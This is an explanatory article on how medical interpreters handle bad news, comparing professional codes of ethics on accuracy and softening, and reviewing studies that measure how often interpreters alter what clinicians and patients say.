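# Medical interpreters and bad news: the duty of accuracy, softening and cultural brokering, and what they imply for AI intermediaries

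## How a medical conversation works through an interpreter

Medical interpreters relay spoken conversation between a clinician and a patient who do not share a language. The need is common. *Interpreting in healthcare* (Bhalla, Iltis and colleagues, 2026) cites census data showing that roughly 27.5 million US residents have limited English proficiency. Professional codes require interpreters to convey everything each side says, but even trained interpreters sometimes change the message. The temptation to do so is easy to see when the message is that a patient has cancer or that treatment has stopped working.

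In one such case, in Australia, an interpreter joined doctors who had a scan to show a patient. A doctor told the patient, "You've got a huge tumor on your kidney," and then, "There's nothing I can do about it." The interpreter balked, later telling researchers that "sometimes you soften things" and saying of the doctor's words, "I could not do that."

Bhalla and colleagues took the quotation from an earlier review of eleven studies, *The emotional effects on professional interpreters of interpreting palliative care conversations* (Hancox, McKiernan and colleagues, 2023). That review took it from *Experiences of interpreters in supporting the transition from oncology to palliative care* (Kirby, Broom and colleagues, 2017), an interview study of 20 professional interpreters who worked in oncology and palliative care (care that aims at comfort when cure is unlikely) at two hospitals in Queensland.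 Of the 20, 90% held national accreditation. The speaker was one of these interpreters, recalling a consultation that nobody recorded. In the passage that both reviews quote, the interpreter does not say what the patient heard instead, or whether the doctor ever found out.

### Three people, two languages

Interpreters work either consecutively, waiting for the speaker to stop, or simultaneously, talking at the same time as the speaker (D.C. Municipal Regulations). Consecutive interpreting is slow. Srivastava (2025), a physician at a hospital where more than half the patients do not speak English, estimates in *The Interpreter* that these patients take at least twice as long as the others, because the interpreter has to understand each thing she says, and jot some of it down, before passing it on.

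Turn-by-turn interpreting also depends on the clinician leaving pauses. Without them, the interpreter has to leave things out. Hancox and colleagues quote a Spanish-speaking interpreter in the United States who described conversations with no time to interpret everything: "You find yourself summarizing." The interpreter then had to guess which parts the patient ought to know, and was unhappy about having to. Even with proper pauses, the interpreter hears the whole sentence before starting to interpret it, which simultaneous work hardly allows, and so has time to find something else to say if they cannot bring themselves to repeat what the clinician said.

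An ordinary consultation through an interpreter can look almost effortless. *‘More At Peace’*, a 2016 KFF Health News article, describes one at a Californian hospital. The physician, Faheem Jukaku, explained to Alfredo David, a 45-year-old mechanic with metastatic cancer, how surgeons would try to ease his symptoms. The interpreter, Veronica Maldonado, sat with Jukaku at David's eye level. She interpreted the doctor's English into Spanish, matching her tone to his delivery, and David's occasional questions into English.

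Interpreters customarily speak in the first person, so when a doctor says "I recommend", the interpreter also says "I recommend", with "I" meaning the doctor. Maldonado's supervisor, Viviana Marquez, advised interpreters on a training course to say "your doctor recommends" in painful moments instead, which puts some emotional distance between the interpreter and the news. The medical facts stay the same, but the patient now hears them as a report of the doctor's opinion.

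Patients do not necessarily follow the convention. Interpreters learn to explain their role at the start of each encounter, but Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which many complained of pressure to skip the explanation because clinicians were short of time. The voice the patient understands is also the interpreter's. "Even though the doctor is speaking, it's my voice they will remember," one interpreter told Emory University's Winship Cancer Institute.

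*Quality of Serious Illness Communication with Hospitalized Limited English Proficient Patients* includes an interview about a case that contrasts with the kidney case. A doctor told a patient that she was dying and needed to accept it, and the interpreter felt bound to repeat everything and did. The patient looked at the interpreter, not the doctor, and said, "So I'm dying." The interpreter said yes, although in principle the doctor should have answered.

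An interpreter can work in person or remotely, and US federal rules (eCFR) count both as language assistance if the interpreter is qualified. Some hospitals share interpreters through video networks, and others use the telephone. A telephone interpreter cannot see the patient's face or the scan the doctor is pointing at. Doctors surveyed in *No Easy Talk*, a study of end-of-life conversations with diverse patients, reported logistical problems with in-person, telephone and video interpreters, and some felt that speaking through any intermediary distanced them psychologically from the patient.

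### Why neither side can check

Usually the interpreter is the only participant who understands everything anyone says, so neither the clinician nor the patient can check whether the interpretation matches the original words.

Clinicians instead have only weak clues, such as the length of an exchange. Srivastava wonders whether it can really take so long to ask about symptoms in another language. A physician whom Bhalla and colleagues quote worries about interpreters who talk at length with a patient and then report a single "yes": "I need to know what I'm missing." But a long exchange might still be excellent interpreting, since languages differ in how many words they need and the interpreter may have had to explain a term.

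A strange answer is another clue that is just as hard to interpret. In GeriPal's *Medicine in Translation*, a clinician recalls using a Mandarin interpreter on the telephone to talk with a patient who had widely metastatic colon cancer. The patient asked what the team would be doing to cure her disease. The clinician could not tell whether the interpreter had made an error, whether Mandarin lacked close equivalents for the English terms, or whether the patient still did not know her diagnosis after five years of illness. Asking again would not have clearly settled which it was, because the same interpreter would have relayed the new question and its answer.

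The patient's reaction is another sign of whether the message got through. "When we get the tears and the reactions," Maldonado told KFF Health News, "we know we've rendered the message." Tears are decent evidence that the patient has understood bad news, but a doctor can learn little from their absence, because a stoical patient can look much the same as one who has heard a milder version.

There are exceptions, such as David, who understood some English. A bilingual relative in the room may also catch a change, although Kirby and colleagues found that interpreters counted the presence of family carers among the difficulties of the job. Researchers check for changes by recording consultations and having a second bilingual person compare each utterance with its rendering (the interpreter's version in the other language), but clinics do not do this routinely. The patient is in a weaker position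 than the doctor. A doctor may notice weeks later that a patient is planning as though cured, but the patient has no original to compare with the interpreter's words.

### Professional and ad hoc interpreters

Clinicians and patients who cannot check an interpretation must judge how far to trust it, and that depends partly on who is interpreting. A professional interpreter is trained and engaged for the task. An ad hoc interpreter is whoever is at hand and speaks both languages, such as a daughter, a friend or a bilingual nurse. Bhalla and colleagues list the concerns researchers associate with ad hoc interpreting: more errors, breaches of privacy, patients who hold back symptoms, lower adherence to treatment and more hospital readmissions. Most writers on the subject advise against it for those reasons. Some patients still prefer a friend to a stranger, and Bhalla and colleagues allow that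 respecting the patient may mean accepting that choice.

The line between the two kinds of interpreter is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Training ranges from a degree to a short certificate course, and no single standard applies to everyone. One patient may also meet both kinds. *The effect of language discordance on the experience of palliative care*, a review of studies, includes a report of services that used medical interpreters for diagnoses and informed consent and relied on family members for every other visit. The professional conveys the diagnosis, and a son or daughter may then handle the questions that come afterwards.

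Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, bars discrimination in health programmes. The current regulations under it require covered organisations to take reasonable steps to give each person with limited English proficiency meaningful access. They took effect on July 5, 2024, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, the federal office that wrote them. Virtually every entity operating in the health care system is covered, according to the National Health Law Program, a US health-law group.

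A *qualified interpreter*, in the legal sense that Bhalla and colleagues set out, has to meet these conditions:

- adherence to accepted principles of interpreter ethics;
- demonstrated proficiency in speaking and understanding English and the other language;
- the ability to interpret effectively, accurately and impartially, with whatever vocabulary the subject needs.

Speaking two languages is therefore not enough. *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, from the trade outlet Slator, quotes the federal office's warning that a bilingual person may be neither comfortable interpreting nor qualified to do it. The first condition matters for bad news because it makes the profession's ethics part of the legal test. Whether an interpreter may soften the news then depends partly on the profession's codes of ethics.

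### Conduit, cultural broker, advocate

People who write about interpreters disagree over what the job is, and they mostly argue in terms of three roles. Bhalla and colleagues counted how often each role comes up in 112 publications that raised an ethical issue about trained interpreters. They drew these from an April 2024 search of PubMed and the MLA International Bibliography, along with websites and a journal issue of interpreters' stories and commentaries.

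In the conduit role, the interpreter transmits what each person says without omissions or additions. Of the 112 publications, 101 discuss this role. Cultural brokering, discussed in 58, means supplying cultural knowledge that the clinician or the patient lacks, for example by telling a doctor that a patient's community treats the word "cancer" as taboo. Advocacy, discussed in 53, means telling the clinical team about needs or wishes that the patient has not voiced.

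The counts overlap because one publication can discuss all three roles. They show how many publications discuss each role, so they don't measure how often interpreters act in it. Bhalla and colleagues chose the three roles before they began reading, so the tally isn't evidence that there are exactly three. The sample includes research, personal narratives and commentary, all in English, and the reviewers did not assess its quality.

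One of their examples shows how the conduit and broker roles differ. A patient nods at everything the doctor says and asks no questions, but their posture suggests they don't understand. An interpreter acting as a conduit stays silent, because nobody has said anything to interpret. A broker might tell the doctor that people in this patient's culture nod out of deference to physicians, and suggest explaining again. Some clinicians would welcome that, while others would call it advocacy or a challenge to their authority.

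The kidney case is harder to classify. A conduit would have said "huge tumor". A broker could have told the doctor that such bluntness would strike this patient as cruel, and an advocate could have pressed for a gentler explanation or asked what help remained. In all three cases, the doctor would have known what was going on. If the interpreter in Queensland quietly substituted milder words, none of the three definitions covers that, though the motive may have been a broker's or an advocate's. It is also hard to judge which of these the patient would have wanted, because Bhalla and colleagues found that researchers had paid very little attention to patients' preferences about interpreters' roles.

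### Bad news and the question it raises

Bad news in medicine is mainly news of a serious diagnosis, a poor prognosis (the likely course of the illness), or the end of treatment aimed at a cure. Research on interpreters tends to use a slightly broader definition. James and Crawford (2021), in *Healthcare interpreters and difficult conversations*, surveyed Australian interpreters about discussions of a serious diagnosis, goals of care, and death or dying. Half of the 94 interpreters in that survey handled such conversations less than once a month, while most of the 142 in an American survey summarised by Hancox and colleagues did so several times a week. Only about half of the American group said the conversations went well.

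Interpreters are seldom clinicians, but hospitals still ask them to take part in medical conversations, as Prentice, Nelson and colleagues observe in *'Don't blame the middle man'*, a study of translators at a British cancer centre. Interpreters learn the news before the patient does, put it into the patient's language, and understand the reply before the clinician does. Hordyk, Macdonald and Brassard (2017) report in *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec* that health teams expect interpreters to pass on terminal diagnoses and news of deaths, a task that Inuit tradition gives to leaders and elders with the experience to bear it.

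A reluctant interpreter could soften the doctor's two sentences about the kidney in several ways. "Huge tumor" could become "a growth", which makes the illness sound less severe. "There's nothing I can do" could become "it will be difficult to treat", which is less certain, or "there's nothing to do for now", which is less final. Any of these changes could affect what the patient decides next, such as whether to seek a second opinion or whether to fly home to see family this month or next year. The original words may also do harm. A patient in shock can stop listening, and a doctor who says that nothing can be done may mean only that surgery is impossible, in which case a faithful rendering passes on a misleading sentence.

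May an interpreter change the message, and if so, may they do it without telling anyone? Bhalla and colleagues think AI tools will probably replace trained interpreters in many settings. The same question would then apply to software, and the doctor and patient would be no better able to check its output than an interpreter's.

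## What accuracy requires under interpreters' codes

To count as qualified under US federal rules, an interpreter must follow the profession's accepted ethical principles, which interpreters' associations have set down in codes. The International Medical Interpreters Association (IMIA) dates its code to 1987 and says it was the first organization to write one specifically for medical interpreters. State associations wrote others, and the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) then set out to write a single national code.

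### The American codes of 2002 to 2005

NCIHC started by comparing ten existing codes. In 2002 it tested a draft with focus groups in nine places, and it later sent out about 2,500 surveys on a second draft and got 500 back. The interpreters who replied strongly agreed with the principles and argued mostly about the commentary, so NCIHC published the principles alone and moved the commentary into a companion document. Both are in NCIHC's *A National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* (2004).

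The code proper has one sentence on accuracy. An interpreter "strives to render the message accurately, conveying the content and spirit of the original" and takes its cultural context into account. Both "strives" and "spirit" are open to interpretation. An interpreter could argue that the doctor who told a patient about a "huge tumor" meant to inform, not frighten, so milder words would better convey the spirit of the remark.

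The commentary is much stricter. NCIHC wanted an interpreted conversation to come as close as possible to one between people who share a language and "an essentially similar cultural frame of reference". People who talk directly censor only themselves, so the interpreter has to pass on everything, the way the speaker said it. Interpreters should "in no instance" omit or distort something because it offends them or makes them uncomfortable. Those who cannot do this should tell both parties and withdraw.

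NCIHC also says that interpreters may not tidy up a derogatory remark because they find it offensive. But if a speaker seems about to offend someone unintentionally, the interpreter may speak in their own voice to warn the speaker, remind them that the interpreter has to convey everything, and let them rephrase. A doctor who rephrases may well choose gentler wording, and the patient will hear what the doctor decided to say.

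Sometimes relatives ask staff to keep a diagnosis from the patient. According to the commentary, some patients want this too, for personal or cultural reasons, but neither the interpreter nor the clinician may decide it alone. They have to settle with the patient what to share and with whom, unless the patient is clearly unable to take part. Patients have the right to know unless they have "explicitly or implicitly indicated otherwise". "Implicitly" is awkward because an interpreter might take a patient's silence or averted eyes as a wish not to know.

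NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) turned the code into 32 working rules. NCIHC surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people about them, and more than 90% approved almost every one. For accuracy, NCIHC set the objective of letting the parties "know precisely what each speaker has said". Interpreters must:

- render everything without adding, omitting or substituting, even if it seems rude or redundant;
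- reproduce the speaker's register (how formal or technical the language is), style and tone;
- tell the parties that they will interpret everything;
- manage the pace of the conversation;
- correct their own errors;
- make it clear when they are speaking for themselves.

Under the rule on register, an interpreter should not replace a doctor's medical term with a simpler explanation unless the patient's language has no equivalent, though the interpreter may ask the doctor to put it more simply. If the doctor says "metastatic", the patient hears the equivalent term and may not know what it means until somebody asks.

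The *California Standards for Healthcare Interpreters* (2002), from the California Healthcare Interpreters Association (CHIA), has similar rules. Interpreters keep the speaker's tone even when it is rude or obscene, and they ask permission before changing the register. The document covers conflicts between principles in more detail than NCIHC's standards do. CHIA lists six principles, gives none precedence, and asks interpreters facing a dilemma to keep in mind the ultimate goal of supporting the patient's health and well-being.

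It also offers a procedure in which the interpreter asks whether there is a problem, states it and ranks the principles that apply, clarifies their own values, weighs the alternatives, acts, and then evaluates the outcome. An interpreter who has softened a prognosis will often be unable to complete the last step, because the patient goes home and the interpreter may never learn what the patient understood or decided as a result.

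In Australia, where the interpreter in the kidney case worked, one code covers interpreters and translators in every field. The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT, 2024) publishes it to regulate its members' conduct, but it also affects non-members. According to AUSIT's *For Students, Educators & Researchers*, candidates must show that they know the code before NAATI, the national accreditation authority, will certify them, and language service providers across the country require interpreters to follow it. An Australian interpreter who softens bad news today is therefore unlikely to do so out of ignorance of professional ethics.

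### How court interpreters' duty differs

Court interpreters work under a narrower rule. The Alaska Court System's *Code of Professional Responsibility for Court Interpreters*, which follows a 1995 national model, forbids them to alter, omit, add or explain anything. They must interpret even obscene, rambling or incoherent statements and apparent mistakes. An interpreter who needs to explain a problem, such as a phrase with no equivalent, has to ask the court's permission.

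Even this code does not require word-for-word interpretation, and treats it as inappropriate where it would distort the meaning. Court interpreters must preserve a speaker's style and register, and should convey emotional emphasis without acting it out. The strictest of these codes is therefore also one of the clearest that accuracy is about meaning, including tone.

The main difference is what each profession tries to reproduce. Alaska's standard is that a person who doesn't speak English should understand as much as an English speaker of similar education and intelligence would. A question that would confuse an English-speaking witness may therefore confuse a witness who doesn't speak English, and the interpreter doesn't clarify it. NCIHC's standard is communication as if the parties shared a culture as well as a language, so a medical interpreter who notices a cultural misunderstanding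 has a reason to point it out.

The two professions also owe their duties to different people. A court interpreter serves the court and the public. A medical interpreter's code makes the patient's well-being a core value alongside faithfulness to the message, so an interpreter who wants to soften a message can cite the patient's well-being as a reason.

### NCIHC's draft revision

NCIHC is revising its code and standards together. In 2024 it collected views from interpreters, their trainers and managers, patients, families and clinicians, according to its *Code of Ethics Feedback Survey*, and then posted a new text online for comment. That text is still titled *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)*, with a note that the feedback will help shape the final version.

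There is no sign yet that NCIHC has adopted the revised code, so the older documents still stand. In April 2026, NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice* web page still offered the 2005 document. The programme of the NCIHC (2026) congress in Providence included a September 26 session on the revised code but did not mention adoption, and at the end of September NCIHC's home page announced no new code.

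NCIHC's draft *Accuracy And Completeness* sets out the principle that interpreters "render the meaning of messages accurately and completely". Its objective is to make communication possible between people who lack a common language or cultural context, whereas the 2005 objective was for the parties to know precisely what each speaker had said. Six standards spell out what interpreters should do, and NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples* provides questions and illustrations for each.

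Standard 1.1 forbids adding, omitting, distorting or substituting *ideas*, whereas the 2005 rule applied to messages. Interpreters must still convey everything, including side comments and rude or irrelevant remarks. Standard 1.2 covers the speaker's "communicative intent", which includes tone of voice, level of terminology and visible emotion. Interpreters should convey expressions of sadness, sympathy, uncertainty and irony, and keep the speaker's level of politeness.

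Under standard 1.3, interpreters ask for clarification when a meaning is unclear. Standard 1.4, on mistakes, is less mechanical than the 2005 rule that an interpreter corrects errors, because interpreters consider how much an error matters to the goals of the conversation and when best to correct it. NCIHC suggests saying, "The interpreter made a mistake." An interpreter who blurted out something milder than the doctor's words could use the same sentence to correct it.

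The remaining two standards are 1.5 and 1.6. Under 1.5, interpreters arrange to hear and see as much as they can, for example by asking someone to move a video screen. Under 1.6, they watch their own emotions, biases and opinions so that these do not affect the interpretation. Standard 1.6 matters for bad news because an interpreter's own distress can make a blunt sentence hard to repeat.

*Core Values*, another part of the NCIHC draft, treats that distress more fully. The four values are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and fidelity. Fidelity to the message means preserving the speaker's intended meaning, tone, style and goals. NCIHC acknowledges that this is hard when the content causes the interpreter discomfort "or even pain". Interpreters who find a message offensive, or are uncomfortable with its content or the feelings in it, must guard against omitting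 or distorting it, consciously or not.

The draft also adopts a newer idea, *communicative autonomy*. In NCIHC's version, this means that people speak for themselves and say what they want to say in their own way. Garcia Beyaert (2015) introduced the idea in *Ethics and Standards* as a fundamental principle for training community interpreters, who work in public services such as hospitals. CCHI (2025), which certifies US healthcare interpreters, cites it as an example of an ethical decision-making framework that a continuing education course can teach for ethics credit.

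NCIHC lists communicative autonomy among the patient's rights, but standard 5.1 extends it to everyone the interpreter serves, including doctors. If an interpreter changes "huge tumor" to "growth", the doctor loses control of what the patient hears. The patient loses autonomy too, because their reply, perhaps "Can it wait until after the summer?", responds to something the doctor did not say. The doctor then has to make sense of a question that seems to ignore the news.

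### Facts, certainty, tone and purpose

"Content and spirit" covers several things, and a rendering can keep some while losing others. Suppose a doctor says, "I'm sorry. The cancer has spread to your liver, and more chemotherapy probably won't help. What matters most to you now?" Each row of the table changes one part of that speech.

| What changes | What the patient hears instead | The result |
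|---|---|---|
| Facts | "The illness has affected your liver." | The patient may not learn that this is cancer, or that it has spread |
| Degree of certainty | "More chemotherapy might not help." | A probable failure sounds like an open question |
| Tone | The same news, without "I'm sorry" | The doctor seems colder than they were |
| Purpose | "Do you need anything now?" | A question about priorities becomes an offer of practical help |

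All four renderings would probably pass unnoticed. Certainty is especially easy to lose because "probably won't" and "might not" both sound cautious, but a patient who hears "might not" has more reason to ask for another round of treatment. The 2004 sentence on accuracy and the six accuracy standards of 2005 do not mention certainty, though their general rule covers it. The draft includes uncertainty in its list of things interpreters should convey. The duty of accuracy also rules out making a message harsher, as when an interpreter turns "probably won't help" into "won't help".

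Interpreting word for word can still mislead the patient. A doctor who calls a biopsy "positive" means that it found disease, but a patient who hears the literal equivalent may think the result is good.

In an end-of-life example from NCIHC, the interpreter cannot be accurate without first finding out what the doctor means. The doctor uses the phrase "comfort measures only" in a family meeting without explaining it. The interpreter asks whether this means stopping curative treatment, starting hospice care or concentrating solely on pain relief. A literal version would not have told the family what the doctor was proposing, and it might have sounded like an offer of extra comforts, when the important word was "only".

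The 2005 register rule creates a milder form of the same difficulty. An interpreter who faithfully renders "metastatic" has kept the facts and the technical style, but the doctor presumably wanted the patient to understand. NCIHC's solution then was for the interpreter to ask the doctor for plainer language. In the draft, interpreters also ask themselves whether promoting understanding guides all their choices of language. This gives them somewhat more freedom over wording, though they still may not substitute ideas.

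An interpreter who keeps every fact but says it more kindly still departs from the accuracy these codes require, because tone is part of the message. The 2004 commentary explains that the way a clinician speaks shows the patient what kind of relationship the clinician is trying to build, and that patients need this information for their decisions as well as the technical kind. A patient who hears brusque news in a warm voice may stay with a doctor they would otherwise have left.

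The draft takes the same position in a scenario about a surgeon who is brusque to the point of severe rudeness. The interpreter conveys the surgeon's tone, then asks the patient whether they feel distressed.

Matching tone across languages is harder than matching facts, however. Directness that is ordinary in one language can sound brutal in another, so a literal translation can make the doctor seem harsher than they were. Gentler wording may then match the doctor's tone better. Similarly, NCIHC's rule on gestures allows an interpreter to replace a culturally specific gesture with one that has the same meaning for the listener.

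Gentler words do not always soften the message. An accurate rendering gives the patient roughly the impression that the doctor's own words would give a listener who shared the doctor's language. "There's nothing I can do about it" is a harsh sentence in English, and a rendering that makes it sound hopeful does more than adjust for linguistic habit. Less extreme cases are difficult to judge, and usually only the interpreter can do so.

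The choice of pronoun raises a similar question. A Californian supervisor advised trainees to switch from "I recommend" to "your doctor recommends" at painful moments. CHIA makes the first person standard but lets interpreters use the third person where "I" would confuse someone or would be culturally inappropriate, and it notes that some Native American and Asian languages may call for this. It does not list emotional distance between the interpreter and the news as a reason. Changing the pronoun doesn't alter the facts or the certainty, so it is a much smaller departure from accuracy than calling a tumor a growth. But the patient may feel that the doctor is less present.

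### Whether judging by outcomes leaves room for softening

The biggest change in the draft code is how interpreters are supposed to use it. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes the code as "not a list of rigid rules to be blindly obeyed". It asks interpreters to consider what is happening, who is involved and what the conversation is for, and then choose the action most likely to lead to the best outcome in that situation. It calls this process context-based ethical reasoning and the code's general approach outcome-based. The council made the change because interpreters now work in more varied settings and with new technology, and have asked for clearer guidance on applying the principles responsibly.

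Other parts of the profession are moving the same way. Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting rewrote its code after a consultation in which people asked for more emphasis on professional judgement than on rigid rules (ITI, 2025). Even court interpreters are discussing such a change. *Time for a Paradigm Shift, Part III*, a blog post for NAJIT, the American association of judiciary interpreters and translators, announced further instalments on overcoming rule-based habits and on what outcome-based thinking would mean for the profession. The post gives its author's opinion, not necessarily the association's.

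An interpreter who wanted to soften bad news could make a reasonable case from NCIHC's draft. Its value of non-maleficence makes interpreters responsible for preventing any harm they know of, and it includes not treating people unkindly. If the interpreter can see that a patient is about to panic and stop listening, a blunt rendering might hurt the patient and convey less, which would work against the draft's objective of communication.

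Several smaller passages also let interpreters adapt their wording to the patient. In the "comfort measures only" scenario, the interpreter aims for a meaning that the patient can understand within their "cultural and emotional context". Under standard 4.1, an interpreter can switch to the patient's preferred term. A patient who always says "the growth" might then hear "growth" each time the doctor says "tumor". That seems harmless if the patient already knows that the growth is cancer, but it is much less harmless if they don't.

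An apparently earlier copy of the draft, on a separate website, went further. In that copy, NCIHC's *Core Values* told interpreters to examine two conflicting values against the best outcome they could hope for. NCIHC's *Scope of Practice*, from the same copy, asks interpreters to consider which options "will produce the most beneficent result" and carry them out. Taken by itself, this instruction would let interpreters put kindness above accuracy whenever they thought the patient would be better off. The current *Core Values* omits the sentence about conflicting values, but this is weak evidence of what NCIHC intends, since an editor may have cut it for many reasons.

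The case against softening starts with NCIHC's guidance that interpreters judge results by how well their actions support the profession's values and goals, which include fidelity. NCIHC also ties beneficence and non-maleficence to accuracy. Interpreters practise beneficence partly by giving both sides the accurate, complete information they need for good decisions, and non-maleficence partly by not leaving mistakes and misunderstandings uncorrected. A patient who goes home believing that the illness is milder than it is has suffered the kind of harm that NCIHC asks interpreters to prevent.

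The rules on difficult content leave even less room for softening. Standard 5.1 requires interpreters to convey the full meaning "even if the content is offensive or causes discomfort". Under Standard 5.2, interpreters should avoid manipulating a message so that someone makes the choice the interpreter thinks best. An interpreter breaks this rule by changing "there's nothing I can do" to "it will be difficult to treat" because they think the patient should keep fighting.

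None of these rules directly addresses an interpreter who softens a message purely to spare the patient. The warning under fidelity is about the interpreter's own discomfort. Standard 5.2 is about steering a choice, and an interpreter may have no particular choice in mind. The general ban in standard 1.1 does apply, because it has no exception for good motives, but it is unclear whether 1.1 limits the interpreter's judgement or is just one of the things to weigh. NCIHC describes its values, principles and standards as a structure that interpreters apply with "ethical flexibility", and does not say which standards, if any, are exempt from that flexibility.

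On balance, the draft forbids interpreters from softening the facts or the certainty of bad news without telling anyone. Outcome-based reasoning supports this as well as the rules do, because it requires comparing all the available actions, not just softening the news and repeating it exactly. The interpreter can also ask the doctor to rephrase or to say what they meant. That can spare the patient the same shock, and the doctor still knows what the patient has heard. Softening would have the better outcome only if asking were impossible or had already failed.

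The draft is less strict about tone. Interpreters must preserve it while allowing for the cultures of both speaker and listener, and two competent interpreters could disagree about how blunt a sentence should sound in Vietnamese. An interpreter determined to soften a message could present much of the softening as a judgement about tone. NCIHC leaves interpreters to assess when they need to announce a technique they use to make a meaning clear, which makes such choices harder to review.

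The hardest case is when a doctor hears the interpreter's concern and still insists on the original words. The 2004 commentary lets the interpreter either convey the message or withdraw, but withdrawing may leave the patient with nobody to interpret. Under the draft, an interpreter would have to weigh that result too and might conclude that a gentler version was the least bad option, though Standard 5.1 would still require the full meaning.

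## How often interpreters change what is said, and how it is measured

Researchers have recorded interpreters in emergency departments, primary care clinics, children's wards, cancer clinics and intensive care units. Interpreters changed some of what was said in every setting, and professional interpreters changed between about a quarter and nearly three quarters of what they relayed. Most of these changes were probably not attempts to soften the message.

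### From a recording to a percentage

The researchers transcribe an audio recording and have someone other than the interpreter under study translate everything said in the other language into English. *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008), a post on the palliative care blog Pallimed, describes how Pham and colleagues did this in a 2008 study of family meetings in intensive care. They hired certified interpreters who had played no part in the meetings and did not know the interpreters who had. The hired interpreters transcribed the non-English speech and translated it into English, and the team ran some checks on their work. The researchers could then compare what the doctor said with an English version of what the family heard.

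This back-translation can introduce errors. If an interpreter chose a gentle word for "dying" and the research translator turns it back into "dying", the softening won't appear in the transcript. The translator can also add softening that the interpreter didn't use. Back-translation should preserve facts such as a dose or the name of an organ fairly well, but it may not preserve tone.

The researchers then divide the conversation into units and compare each one with the interpreter's version. Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015), in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance*, studied 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public hospital clinic in Northern California. Their unit was a stretch of continuous speech that ended when the speaker paused or someone else began. Units ranged from a single phrase to several paragraphs.

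The percentage of units altered depends heavily on how a unit is defined. Suppose a doctor says three sentences without stopping, and the interpreter leaves out the last. If all three sentences are one unit, the interpreter has altered 100% of the units. If each sentence is a unit, the figure is 33%.

Coders then label each mismatch. The table below lists the six labels for inaccurate interpreting that Nápoles and colleagues used, with invented examples based on the Australian doctor's two sentences, "You've got a huge tumor on your kidney" and "There's nothing I can do about it."

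| Label | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves something out | The patient hears only the first sentence |
| Addition | Adds something nobody said | "The nurses will look after you" |
| Substitution | Replaces something with words that mean something else | "You've got a growth on your kidney" |
| Editorialising | Adds a personal opinion | "I think you should ask another doctor" |
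| Answering for someone | Replies to a question without passing it on | The patient asks, "Am I dying?" and the interpreter says no |
| False fluency | Uses a wrong or invented word | A made-up word for "kidney" |

KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* gives an example of false fluency, calling an ear an "ear-o" when the Spanish word is "oreja". Nápoles and colleagues also had two labels for accurate interpreting, one of which covered interpreters who asked a question to check their understanding. If a unit contained several errors, the coders recorded only the one that departed furthest from what the speaker meant. An interpreter who called the tumor a growth and dropped the second sentence would therefore be recorded as making only one error.

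The last step is to judge how much each mismatch mattered. In the Californian study, two of the four coders were internists (doctors of general adult medicine), and they graded every error from clinically insignificant to highly significant. They adapted the scale from Gany and colleagues, dropping its top grade, "potentially life threatening", because they found no error that severe. In one error they rated highly significant, a physician said a patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four, so the patient could have taken as much as six grams a day.

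These grades are the coders' opinions of what an error could have done. Nobody checked whether the patient took the extra tablets. The coders did not know which kind of interpreter they were assessing, and they discussed disagreements until they reached consensus, which makes the grades more consistent.

### "Alteration" and "error"

Nápoles and colleagues call a mismatch an error, as do Flores and colleagues, who carried out two studies of interpreted medical visits. Pham's team and several later groups prefer "alteration". A group of Australian cancer researchers uses the term "nonequivalent" interpretation.

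The choice between "error" and "alteration" affects how researchers treat helpful changes. If a family has never heard of hospice care and the interpreter adds a short explanation, a coder who compares the two versions has to record an addition. Calling it an error treats the explanation as a mistake before anyone has asked whether it helped, while calling it an alteration leaves that question for the next stage, when Pham's team judged each significant change as positive or negative. The team also recommended that doctors meet interpreters before a conference and discuss whether they want strict linguistic interpreting or something closer to cultural brokering, which suggests that the team did not regard every departure from the original as a mistake.

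The term "error" also has merit. It is the right word when an interpreter gives the wrong dose of Tylenol, and the codes forbid unannounced additions and omissions whether or not they help.

Researchers also define the categories differently. Nápoles and colleagues use "editorialising" to mean that an interpreter adds a personal opinion. Pham's team, according to Pallimed, used it for any passage that combined at least two of omission, addition and substitution. Editorialising was one of the two most common alterations in Pham's study and made up no more than 4% of the units in the Californian one, but the two figures measure different things. Pham's result therefore does not show that interpreters in intensive care often offer their opinions.

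### Ordinary consultations

In a 2003 study that included professional interpreters, which was rare at the time, Flores and colleagues counted an average of 31 errors per encounter. More than half of the errors could have affected the patient's clinical outcome.

Their larger study, from 2012, covered 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professional interpreters worked at 20 of the visits, ad hoc interpreters worked at 27, and nobody interpreted at the other ten. The researchers found 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% had potential clinical consequences. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter.

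These percentages are shares of the errors made, not of everything interpreted. Of the errors professionals made, 12% could have had consequences, but this doesn't show how many errors they made in total. An interpreter who makes 100 errors, 12 of them consequential, has a lower percentage than one who makes ten errors, two of them consequential, but makes six times as many consequential errors.

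The figures on training are more informative because they include the number of errors. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, against 33 for those with less. Only 2% of the better-trained group's errors were potentially consequential, compared with 12% for the others. Multiplying the two gives a very rough estimate of one potentially consequential error in every four visits for the better-trained interpreters and four in every visit for the rest. Years of experience made no detectable difference. But the researchers did not assign training at random, and people who complete 100 hours may be more careful to begin with. They said only that a 100-hour requirement "might have a major impact".

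Nápoles and colleagues coded 2,944 units of speech from the Californian clinic and found errors in 30%. Ad hoc interpreters, who were four adult children of patients and one nurse, made errors in 54% of units. The professionals, who had taken a 40-hour course and a proficiency exam, made errors in 25% of units when they were in the room and 23% when they worked by video. Ad hoc interpreters left things out in 33% of units, compared with 16% for professionals, and answered on somebody's behalf in 16%, compared with 1%. The average visit contained 27 errors. The internists rated 7.1% of errors moderately or highly significant, or about two per visit and 2% of all coded units.

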